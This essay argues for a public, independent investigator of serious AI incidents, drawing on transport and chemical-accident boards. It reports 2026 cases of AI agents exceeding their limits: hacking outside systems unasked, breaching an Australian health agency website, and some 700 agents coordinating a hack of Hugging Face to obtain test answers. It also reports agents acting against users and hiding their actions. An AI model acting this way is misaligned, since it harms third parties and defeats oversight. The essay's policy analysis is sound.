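# How to fund a public investigator of serious AI incidents and keep it independent

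## What public accident investigators do, and who investigates AI incidents now

A public investigator is a state body that investigates accidents to prevent similar ones, and does not regulate or punish. The best-known rules for this work are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. Annex 13 says that the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Many countries have applied the idea to ships, trains and pipelines, and the United States also has a body that investigates accidents at chemical plants.

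No country has set up a public investigator for serious AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm to people, property, infrastructure or security. For now, the companies whose models caused the incidents do most of the investigating. These are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models.

### How an accident investigation runs

An investigation starts with a notification. American chemical plants, for instance, have eight hours to tell the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) about an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage to property. The investigator then decides whether to investigate. Few bodies have the resources to take every case, so they choose the deadliest accidents and the ones they seem likely to learn from.

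Investigators next try to secure the evidence before anyone clears it away. They look for wreckage, control-room logs, maintenance records and emails, and try to interview the people who were there while memories are fresh. The law usually lets them enter the site and compel documents and testimony. They first reconstruct what happened, minute by minute, and then work out why. Working out why is slower and more expensive because an operator's mistake is rarely the whole explanation. Investigators also have to examine earlier decisions, such as how the display that misled the operator was designed and how many people were assigned to the shift.

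Before publishing, many investigators send a confidential draft to the people and organisations it criticises. The recipients can point out errors and object, but the investigator decides what to change. The published report sets out the causes and usually ends with safety recommendations. Those to whom the recommendations are addressed must usually reply but need not accept them. The US transportation secretary, for example, has 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and may refuse it. If a danger cannot wait for the final report, the investigator can issue an urgent recommendation.

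The investigation of the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how an inquiry can find causes beyond the immediate error. Workers restarting a tower overfilled it with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. A short inquiry could have stopped at the workers' mistake. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated for two years and found a level gauge that misread, operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for weeks without a day off, and budget cuts that BP's executives had ordered. It also found that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had rarely inspected refineries thoroughly. Five months into the investigation, the board issued an urgent recommendation, and BP responded by setting up an outside panel on its safety culture.

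The explosion also led to regulatory, criminal and civil proceedings. OSHA fined BP about $21 million for breaking its rules. Federal prosecutors secured a guilty plea and a $50 million fine from a BP subsidiary. Injured workers and bereaved families sued, and BP set aside $1.6 billion to compensate them. A regulator asks whether a company broke a rule, a prosecutor whether someone committed a crime, and a civil court who owes money to whom. They can answer all of these questions without finding out how to prevent the next explosion, particularly when everybody followed the rules and the rules were inadequate.

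An inquiry like the CSB's is a no-blame investigation, which looks into causes and does not decide legal fault or liability. It can still criticize a company, and the Texas City report harshly criticized BP. Leaving fault undecided encourages witnesses to talk, because they speak more freely to someone who is not building a case against them. US law therefore keeps the CSB's conclusions out of suits for damages. The drawback is that a family that wants somebody to answer for a death has to go to the courts for that.

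### Independent of whom?

The CSB had to criticise one of the world's largest oil companies and a regulator in the same federal government that funds the CSB. Sometimes investigators have to examine the government's own decisions. In February 2022, a Dutch Safety Board report on the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic faulted the national response for leaving nursing home residents badly protected. An investigator who needs the goodwill of a company, a regulator or a minister will find it hard to write a critical report about them, and readers will find it hard to believe a favourable one.

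Independence from industry and independence from politics are separate problems. Companies can influence an investigator through the experts and data it borrows from them, through staff who hope for better-paid jobs in industry, and through any funding they provide. Politicians can influence it through appointments, its legal remit and its budget. A remedy for one problem may well worsen the other. If the legislature funds the investigator by appropriation (money it votes for a public body, usually for one fiscal year), politicians control all of the funding even though companies control none of it.

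An investigator can also be more or less independent in practice than it is in law. The CSB has strong legal protections, yet the White House has repeatedly proposed giving it no money. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) and Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) look less independent because they sit inside the Department for Transport and are funded by it, but their chief inspectors decide for themselves what a report will conclude.

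The table lists the investigators whose records are most useful for designing an AI equivalent.

| Body | Country | Sectors | Founded | Who pays | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | US | Chemical plants, refineries | 1990 in law, 1998 in practice | Congress, by annual appropriation | Congress |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | US | Air, road, rail, sea, pipelines | 1967 | Congress, by annual appropriation | Congress |
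| Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) | UK | Railways, trams | 2005 | Department for Transport | Transport secretary |
| Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) | UK | Ships | 1989 | Department for Transport | Transport secretary |
| Transportation Safety Board (TSB) | Canada | Air, rail, sea, pipelines | 1990 | Parliament, by annual appropriation | Parliament, through a minister other than the transport minister |
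| Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) | Australia | Air, rail, sea | 1999 | Mainly the federal budget | Transport minister |
| Dutch Safety Board | Netherlands | Almost any sector | 2005 | State budget | Parliament, through the justice and security minister |

Taxpayers pay most or all of the cost in every row of the table. The Dutch board's work comes closest to AI because its remit is so broad. In 2021 it published an investigation of security holes in software made by the company Citrix, so investigators have already used the no-blame method at least once in a case with no wreckage.

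### Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026

A public investigator of AI incidents would have had many cases to investigate in the second half of 2026. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported in December that models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had hacked into outside computer systems over about six months. Many of these hacks happened while the companies were testing the models, and in many cases no human had asked for anything illegal. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already published a study in May of the big developers' internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some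 of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that the companies largely controlled both the investigation of these events and what the public learned about them. They let some outside organisations in, but they set the scope, terms and time frames. Anthropic, for instance, published its own assessment of how its models had behaved. The assessment may be honest, but an outsider has little means of telling.

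#### The Services Australia breach

The best-documented case is a small breach at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that somebody had asked to research medical spending broke into the agency's health spending statistics website and retrieved public and non-public data. The date comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to assemble a timeline.

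OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of a very large number of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after that record. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of it nine days after the email was sent. Both the company and the government were slow, and neither has much reason to look for evidence of that.

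Officials also had to rely on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), they were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until the company gave them a technical briefing, almost two weeks after the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, he dated it to 18 July. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted four days later, and the tabled documents both date it to June. An investigator would normally clear up a month's discrepancy in the date of an accident within the first days.

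The harm was slight. The government said that the agent had reached no personal information, and Albanese later described the direct implications as minor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had handled the incident badly. A transport investigator would probably classify the incident as a near miss, which such bodies value because they can learn from it before anyone dies.

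Australia held a different kind of inquiry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a "rapid review" of the government's preparedness and response, working with several agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* list Services Australia, the agency that had suffered the breach and overlooked the email, as one of them. The reviewers were also to consider whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, and Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The inquiry therefore combined learning from the incident with assigning blame, which a no-blame investigator exists to keep separate.

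The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it has not released the full report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He may be right, but the public still lacks the analysis needed to judge the recommendations. The government also plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people capable of investigating serious AI incidents.

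#### The outside look at the Hugging Face hack

The closest thing to an independent investigation in 2026 came after a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test they were taking from the platform, which developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher did so and published a 91-page report on 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

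The outside investigators' work was useful. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that around 1,200 agents had been collaborating on a message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. One of its teams saw agents using the message board in late May, another found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage on the board set off a security incident on 5 July. The hack came on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was going on. A good accident report includes a detailed timeline like this. The investigators also stated that, apart from cases they flagged, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, and METR put this statement at the start of the text.

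The conditions were still poor. The requirements METR had set out beforehand for a proper investigation included, according to The Decoder, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The three investigators got six days on the premises and had to review well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. They received a much more complete dataset only on their last visit, and it considerably changed their understanding of events. They never got access to the unreleased model that had powered 95% of the agents.

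OpenAI also set the period the team could examine. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, gives it as 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, while Jackson and Ford give 26 June to 13 July. Both may be right, since METR wrote that the team had focused "mostly" on the shorter period. Either period began weeks after the first signs in May and ended before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. For the run-up and the aftermath, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report.

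METR stated that the team took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but the investigators still depended on the company for access, data, time and tools. Three people could not read a million messages in six days, so they had one of OpenAI's models do much of the reading, even though that model had taken part in the activity under investigation. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that this used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

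The problem is that companies decide whether to invite investigators and whom to invite. OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone, and it chose investigators whom Jackson and Ford count among the most respected in their field. The next company could invite nobody or choose less critical investigators.

Prosecutors can't easily fill the gap either. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intend to gain access without authorisation, and in many of these cases Johnson found no human who had intended it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank sceptical of new AI rules, told Congress in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions" about how to build the test environments, what goals to set and how to supervise the runs. He was arguing for using existing law, but these are also the kinds of decisions that accident investigators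 examine, and they can do so whether or not anyone broke the law.

### What the reporting laws require

Several laws now require frontier developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering, for example, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Based on the published facts, the Australian breach would probably not qualify, and a report to the California office would not have informed the Australian government anyway. The state also exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised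 summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits are useful for checking each year whether a company keeps its commitments, but auditors aren't called in to investigate incidents. In December, Congress was still debating federal reporting duties and a Senate bill to create an investigation board.

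In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, so it has some of the powers an investigator would want. But it is a regulator, and the Commission can fine the companies it questions, so their lawyers will treat every answer as potential evidence.

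These laws require incidents to be reported, which is only the first step of an investigation. None of them creates a team to go in, gather the evidence and publish the causes. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, Article 73 of the EU's act requires the system's provider to "perform the necessary investigations" once a serious incident has been reported.

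## Deciding where the investigator sits in government

A bill to create an AI investigator must specify which minister, if any, the investigator answers to. That choice usually determines who pays the staff and who appoints the chief, and it largely determines whose mistakes the investigators will find awkward to write about.

### The options, from nearest to furthest

One option is to put the investigator inside the regulator, so that the officials who write the rules and inspect the companies also investigate accidents. This has clear advantages, because the regulator already employs people who understand the technology and can already demand documents. It can also act at once on what it learns. If its investigators find a dangerous valve, it can ban the valve the next day, while a separate investigator would have to write a recommendation and wait for a reply.

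The regulator's own actions are often part of the explanation for an accident. In *Independence in Investigation of Transport Accidents* (2019), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit, rules out inspectorates and regulators as investigators because their own procedures and past actions may come into question. ETSC took much of its argument from Pieter van Vollenhoven, a former chairman of the Dutch Safety Board, who had reason to favour boards like the one he led, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Witnesses also have reason to withhold information from an official who can fine their employer.

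A ministry branch whose chief is protected, like Britain's MAIB or RAIB, is one step more independent. This suits a small body because the ministry can provide the offices, lawyers and IT support that would otherwise take up a good part of its budget. The weakness is that transport ministries tend to own, fund or supervise the transport systems their branches investigate.

A separate agency, such as the NTSB or the CSB, has its own statute, staff and budget, and it can criticise any department without criticising its own boss. But it also has its own overheads, and no cabinet minister loses anything if it closes, which makes it vulnerable when the finance ministry looks for savings.

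The option furthest from the ministry is a body that belongs to parliament. State auditors already work like this. The head of Britain's National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons, and the US Government Accountability Office is part of Congress. The main accident investigators are not quite so independent of ministers, and even Canada's TSB reports to parliament through one. American intelligence agencies have long resisted the Government Accountability Office's requests for access, which suggests that an AI investigator belonging to parliament could meet similar resistance.

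Some governments would rather appoint a panel after each disaster than keep a permanent body. ETSC warns against relying on such panels, because the circumstances in which a panel is set up tend to shape its powers. Australia's rapid review of the Medicare breach had this problem, since the government wrote the review's terms after it knew which of its agencies had overlooked the email.

### How the American and British investigators separated

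Congress created the NTSB in a 1966 law, and the board opened in April 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. It took over air crash investigations from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had also regulated airlines' fares and routes. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, so the investigator was in the same department as the agency it would most often have to criticise. But the law gave the board's members the final say over their conclusions, and the department mostly provided administrative support.

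The board could identify problems from inside the department. In June 1972, the rear cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB urged the FAA to require changes to the door, but the FAA relied on the manufacturer's voluntary service bulletins instead. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, and the NTSB left the department on 1 April 1975. Congress's reasoning, which ETSC reproduces, was that the board had to appraise other agencies' practices and rules and might have to reach conclusions adverse to them or their officials. Congress found that no agency could do that properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other department". The DC-10 case only partly supports this. A fully independent board would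 have had no more power to make the FAA act in 1972, though it would have found it easier to complain loudly when the FAA didn't.

Britain made a smaller separation between investigators and regulators. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. At the time, the Department of Transport's marine surveyors enforced ship safety rules and also investigated accidents. After a judge's inquiry, Parliament provided for separate marine accident inspectors, and the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) opened in 1989. The inspectors stayed in the department but no longer worked for the people who enforced the rules.

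The railways took longer to get a separate investigator. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside London's Paddington station, and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The Railway Inspectorate regulated railway safety and also normally investigated rail accidents, so in a normal investigation the inspectors would have had to examine why they themselves had let this continue. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended a separate investigator. Parliament legislated for one in 2003, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) started work in October 2005, six years after the crash.

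A protected branch of a ministry can apparently criticise the ministry, but its report may not settle a politically sensitive case. In November 2021, at least 27 people died when an inflatable boat carrying migrants sank in the Channel. The MAIB investigated, although it belongs to the same department as the coastguard, which coordinated the British rescue effort. Its 2023 report found that a lack of aerial surveillance had hampered the search, an unwelcome finding for the department. But this was the most politically sensitive case the branch had handled, and its report didn't settle the matter. The government also set up a separate independent inquiry, led by a retired judge.

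### The European legal test

European Union law lets countries choose among these models, provided their choice meets certain requirements. For railways, these are in Article 22 of the Rail Safety Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Each country must have a permanent investigating body with at least one investigator able to take charge after an accident, so it can't rely on one-off panels.

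Article 22 requires two degrees of independence. The investigating body must be independent "in its organisation, legal structure and decision-making" from train operators, from the infrastructure manager (the company or agency that runs the track), from several bodies that charge for track or certify equipment, and from anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. It only has to be "functionally independent" from the safety regulator, so a country may keep its investigator fairly close to the regulator as long as the regulator can't steer the investigations. The Ladbroke Grove experience suggests that this second standard is slightly too weak.

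The body must also be able to obtain sufficient resources, and its investigators need a status that guarantees their independence. It may investigate accidents in other sectors if this doesn't endanger that independence. Directive 2009/18/EC similarly requires the investigator of ship accidents to be independent of any party whose interests could conflict with its task. A 2024 amendment keeps this principle and extends the rules to some accidents on small fishing boats. Countries have until June 2027 to put the amendment into national law.

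#### Commission v Poland

The leading case on the test began on 18 October 2016, when the European Commission sued Poland (Official Journal of the European Union, *Asunto C-530/16*, 2017). It relied on Article 21 of the previous rail safety directive, from 2004, which had the same core wording as today's Article 22. According to the Official Journal's summary, the European Commission complained that Poland's rail accident commission was an integral part of the transport ministry and did not act in its own name. The minister appointed and dismissed its chair, deputies and members.

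The EU Court of Justice ruled against Poland on 13 June 2018 over the arrangements for its rail investigators. The Polish government set out the court's reasoning in a bill it sent to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament (*Projekt ustawy o zmianie ustawy o transporcie kolejowym*, 2019). The state owned PKP PLK, which managed the track, and the transport minister exercised the state's powers as owner. The investigators worked in the same minister's ministry. Up to 12 permanent members were full-time employees there and carried out their duties in the minister's name, and the minister controlled their money.

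The court reasoned from these two facts that an investigator under the minister's control can't be independent of a company he also controls, because he could influence the investigators not to point out the company's failings. It therefore found that Poland had failed to guarantee the commission's independence from PKP PLK in its organisation and decisions. Because the argument rests on what a minister could do, it doesn't require proof that any minister ever pressured an investigator. Such proof would be very hard to get.

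The objection was to one minister holding both roles, and Poland chose the cheapest way to end that. The bill moved the investigation commission to the interior ministry and made the interior minister responsible for appointing its members and funding it. The government explained that the police and fire service, which also attend rail crashes, already answered to that ministry. It considered a separate office, possibly shared with the other transport investigators, but rejected it because it would take much longer and need money that was not in the 2019 budget. Parliament passed the change as the Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o transporcie kolejowym* (2019) on 30 August 2019, almost three years after the European Commission had gone to court.

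This removed the conflict the court had identified but left a smaller one. The interior minister doesn't own a railway, but the investigator now works under the same minister as the police and firefighters, and may well need to criticise how they handled a crash.

In a similar dispute, Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport defended keeping the country's investigator in a ministry. It argued that each country may arrange the unit as it sees fit so long as the unit's decisions are independent, and that Austria and Ireland also had their investigators in their transport ministries. The Commission took Bulgaria to court anyway, over both the unit's independence and its resources, according to Railway Gazette. Bulgaria had a point, since the directive doesn't mention ministries, but after the Polish judgment its argument works only for a ministry that has no railway to protect.

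### Moving an investigator after a disaster

Spain chose the approach that Poland had thought too slow and expensive. Its *Ley 2/2024, de 1 de agosto* (BOE, 2024) created a single independent authority for rail, sea and air accidents, to replace three commissions in the transport ministry. The preamble describes the law as the latest step in gradually strengthening investigators' independence.

But the law did not itself create the authority. The government first had to approve a detailed statute, and the law gave it a year to do so. By 18 January 2026, the law was 17 months old and there was still no statute. That day, two high-speed trains collided at Adamuz in Andalusia, killing 46 people. The old rail commission therefore took the case. It still sat in the transport ministry, an arrangement the law was meant to end. The ministry was also responsible for Adif, the public body that manages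 the track, and for Renfe, the state train operator, which ran one of the two trains.

The cabinet approved the statute on 24 February, five weeks after the crash. The BOE's *Real Decreto 141/2026, de 25 de febrero* (2026) gave the minister two months to propose a president and kept the old commissions running until the new council held its first meeting. According to Abuín (2026), in *La nueva autoridad de investigación de accidentes se constituirá*, the lower house's transport committee rejected a government candidate for the council because of his role in the 2013 Angrois rail crash, and approved a replacement in late June. The cabinet appointed the president and six members on 7 July. Abuín (2026), in *El Gobierno aprueba el nombramiento de presidente y consejeros de la comisión*, reported the government's announcement that the authority would start work that month and take over the open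 investigations. These include the Adamuz crash and the sinking of the trawler Villa de Pitanxo, in which 21 people died.

Even then the authority would depend partly on the ministry. The decree transfers the old commissions' staff to the authority and has the ministry go on providing common services until the authority has its own. The authority has six months to draw up its list of posts, and new posts must fit criteria set by the finance and civil service ministries. It has 18 months to set up its management systems, including those for responding to accidents and investigating them. That deadline falls around the beginning of 2028, about three and a half years after the law. The Spanish design still has merits. The merger should save money by sharing staff and services, and the committee's veto was real scrutiny. But anyone drafting a bill for an AI investigator should assume that the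 first big accident will come before the office is ready, and should name someone to investigate in the meantime.

South Korea had to deal with its accident board's ties to the transport ministry in the middle of an investigation. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air jet landed on its belly at Muan airport, ran off the runway and hit a concrete-filled embankment that held a navigation antenna. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. The ministry oversees the country's airports, so it had to explain why there was concrete at the end of a runway. But the aviation and railway accident board was part of that ministry, and the board's chair was a former ministry official. He stepped down within weeks, and the ministry removed from the case its own head of aviation policy, who also sat on the board.

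In July 2025 the board was ready to present evidence that the pilots had shut down the less damaged of their two engines after a bird strike. Bereaved families protested that the investigators were blaming dead pilots and sparing the ministry, and the board called off its briefing. The finding may well be correct, but the families had no particular reason to believe it from a board inside the ministry. About a year after the crash, parliament voted to move the board out of the ministry and place it under the prime minister.

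The Korean case best shows why an investigator's place in government matters, even if good investigators would be honest anywhere. People outside can see which part of government houses the investigators, but not whether they are honest.

### England's plan to move closer

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) applies the methods of accident investigation to patient safety. It began in 2017 as a branch hosted by one of the bodies that ran the health service. Parliament made it independent in October 2023 and gave legal protection to what staff tell it in confidence.

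Less than two years later, in July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Dash argued that too many organisations were making too many recommendations about patient safety, with too little attention to their cost. The government accepted the proposal in its ten-year health plan. Because HSSIB exists by statute, the merger requires new legislation.

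Dash's complaint is reasonable, but it's less clear that addressing it requires a merger. A hospital that receives hundreds of recommendations from a dozen bodies will probably not implement them all, and an investigator who never has to pay for anything can forget that money spent on one danger is not available for another. A regulator might choose better, but requiring the investigator to cost each recommendation and coordinate with the regulator would deal with most of the problem. A merger would also discourage candour. The review proposed making HSSIB a distinct branch within the regulator, with its protections intact, but a nurse who has given the wrong drug would have to trust that what she says to one part of the Care Quality Commission will never reach another. By the time she reported, Dash also chaired NHS England, which runs the health service and receives recommendations from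 HSSIB.

### A board that faults its own government

The NTSB's investigation of the January 2025 collision over Washington shows how being separate from the ministry can help an investigator examine the government itself. An American Airlines regional jet was about to land when an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew into its path, and 67 people died. The FAA controlled the airspace and the Army flew the helicopter, so most of the organisations the board had to examine belonged to the federal government.

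After a year, the board traced the collision largely to the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route properly, and not acted on warnings of a possible collision. The investigation produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of published evidence (NTSB, 2026). Investigators also simulated the airliner's flight with ADS-B In, a system that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In the simulation, the crew got a first warning 59 seconds before the collision and another at 35 seconds. The board recommended that the FAA require the system wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions, and that the Pentagon fit it to military aircraft too.

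The board then challenged Congress. In February 2026 four of its members, including the chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to the leaders of two House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act as introduced. They objected that the bill, a response to the crash, would leave out many of the board's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The board also published a document comparing the bill with the recommendations. Its director of aviation safety complained of efforts to "water-down" the board's work.

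A unit of the FAA probably wouldn't have written that report, and a branch of the Department of Transportation might not have published that letter. But one case can't prove that the separation of 1975 made the difference, and this collision was so public that any investigator would have been under pressure to be thorough. Independence also didn't ensure that the NTSB's recommendations were followed. The board had asked the FAA for ADS-B In well before the crash and was now asking again.

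### Where this leaves an AI investigator

A transport ministry has an obvious conflict of interest when a train crashes on its track, but AI creates conflicts of interest across most of the government.

One government can promote, test and buy the same AI model, and also use it in its military. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, often before release. The department is also responsible for attracting AI companies and investment, and has signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covering the use of their models in public services. In the United States, the equivalent testing centre is in the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025.

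If Britain put an AI investigator in its technology department, the arrangement would probably fail the test applied in the Polish case. The minister in charge of the investigator would also be in charge of persuading frontier developers to invest in Britain. The conflict is weaker than Poland's in one respect, because Poland owned its track and the British government doesn't own these companies. But Article 22 also covers any party whose interests could conflict with the investigator's task, and that would seem to include a minister who has just announced a new data centre with a company. The EU's rail rules don't apply to AI or to Britain, but they are the most carefully worked-out test available.

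Poland's remedy, a ministry without a railway, doesn't transfer well either, because it is much harder to find a ministry without a stake in AI. The interior ministry's police use it, the defence ministry buys it and the health ministry is counting on it to shorten waiting lists. South Korea's solution, the prime minister's office, is worse for AI than for aviation because heads of government like to announce AI strategies themselves. In Australia, the Prime Minister's department led the review of the Medicare breach, even though the matters needing review included how the centre of government had handled the news.

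An AI investigator has more reason than a rail investigator to sit outside the ministries, because it might have to fault the technology department in one case and the defence ministry in the next. The British model of a protected branch within a department has worked tolerably well because a ship or train accident usually involves a single, obvious department. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks from inside the Department of Homeland Security, lacked distance from the ministries. A separate agency would have it, and the Washington collision suggests that such an agency can investigate the armed forces as well as civilians, at least when the accident happens in public.

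#### Why the testing institute should not investigate

The most tempting shortcut is to give the job to an AI security institute, which already has the technical staff, computing power, security clearances and working relationships with the companies. Building these elsewhere would take years and mean competing for some of the world's most expensive employees.

An institute that both tested models and investigated incidents would sometimes have to investigate its own staff, as the Railway Inspectorate would have had to at Ladbroke Grove. For example, an institute might test a model for two weeks before release and report that the model's safeguards against helping hackers look adequate. If the model helped to shut down a hospital network three months later, an investigator would want to know why the tests missed this. Perhaps the institute had too little time, the company withheld the final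 version, or the testers never tried the method the attackers used. An institute investigating itself might go easy on the tests, or be too hard on the company to draw attention away from them.

The institutes also face a difficulty that railway inspectors never had, because they have depended largely on companies' goodwill for early access to models. An institute that publishes a damning report may get the next model later, or with less help. Companies would also have reason to hold back during testing if what they showed the testers could appear in an accident report. Combining the two jobs could therefore damage the testing as well as the investigations.

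If the investigator sits inside the institute, barring the people who tested a model from investigating it would be better than nothing. But it wouldn't help much if the failure lay in the institute's general method, its budget or its agreement with the company, because the investigators would still be criticising their own director.

It makes more sense to let the investigator borrow the institute's people and machines while making its own decisions. The Rail Safety Directive lets an investigating body ask its counterparts in other countries, or the EU's railway agency, for expertise and technical analysis, as long as this doesn't undermine its independence. An AI investigator could get similar help from its national institute, excluding anyone who had worked on the model, and could treat the institute's test records like any other evidence. If the institute itself is in question, the investigator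 could turn to another country's institute. It would need to check each time that the second institute wasn't also involved, since the British and American institutes have tested some models jointly.

The strongest argument for keeping the investigator close to the regulator is speed, and it is stronger for AI than for chemical plants. A refinery stands for decades, but a company may replace a model within months, so a report that takes two years could describe a system nobody uses any more. However, a separate investigator doesn't stop the regulator from acting before the report is finished. The investigator can alert the regulator with an urgent recommendation, a power that even the Polish bill, despite its economies, gave to the commission's chair.

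A country that finds a new agency too expensive could add AI to the work of an existing investigator that is already separate from the technology ministry. ETSC notes that Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands have independent investigations across all sectors, and the NTSB has long held that the same approach works for any kind of transport accident and that a single body carries more authority than several small ones. Such a body would bring experienced interviewers and an established reputation. It would know very little about language models at first, and its AI team would have to compete for money with plane crash investigators. Those problems still seem easier to fix than a conflict of interest, because an agency can hire engineers but has no say over which minister it reports to.

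## Appointing, protecting and removing the people in charge

Politicians usually choose an agency's leaders, even when the agency is outside the ministries. If those politicians can also dismiss the leaders at will, the leaders have a reason to go easy on the government.

### One chief inspector or a board

Britain puts one person in charge of each branch. The transport secretary appoints the RAIB's chief inspector under the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 and the MAIB's under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. Neither act sets a term of office, demands particular qualifications or lists grounds for dismissal. The chief inspectors' main protection is that they are civil servants. They are hired through open competition, and to dismiss one, a minister would have to follow the civil service's ordinary employment rules.

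The United States and Canada use boards. At the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), staff investigate and write a draft report. In major cases, the board members then discuss the draft at a public meeting, amend it and vote on it.

A chief inspector can usually approve a report faster than a board, because only one person has to sign it. Board members have to read drafts, settle their differences and find a date to meet, and US open-meetings law largely stops them from settling those differences together in private. Responsibility is also clearer when one person signs. A board spreads it among several people, but its members can publish dissents, which show readers where the evidence was thin.

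The main argument for a board is independence. One bad appointment can ruin an office with a single chief, and dismissing the chief leaves it without a leader in the middle of a case. A five-member board that loses one member still has four who know the evidence. But a single chief can also be independent, because a career official who isn't hoping for reappointment has little reason to please politicians. Steve Clinch ran the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) from 2010 to 2018, under four transport secretaries, with none of the legal protection that American board members had on paper.

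Australia combines the two forms. The ATSB has a chief commissioner, who runs the bureau, and at least two other commissioners. This would suit a small AI investigator, which needs someone to make quick decisions in the first days of a case and probably can't justify five full-time members.

### The rules for a board

The American rules are in 49 U.S.C. 1111 for the NTSB and 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6) for the CSB. The two sets of rules are similar, but the CSB's are looser in several ways that later mattered.

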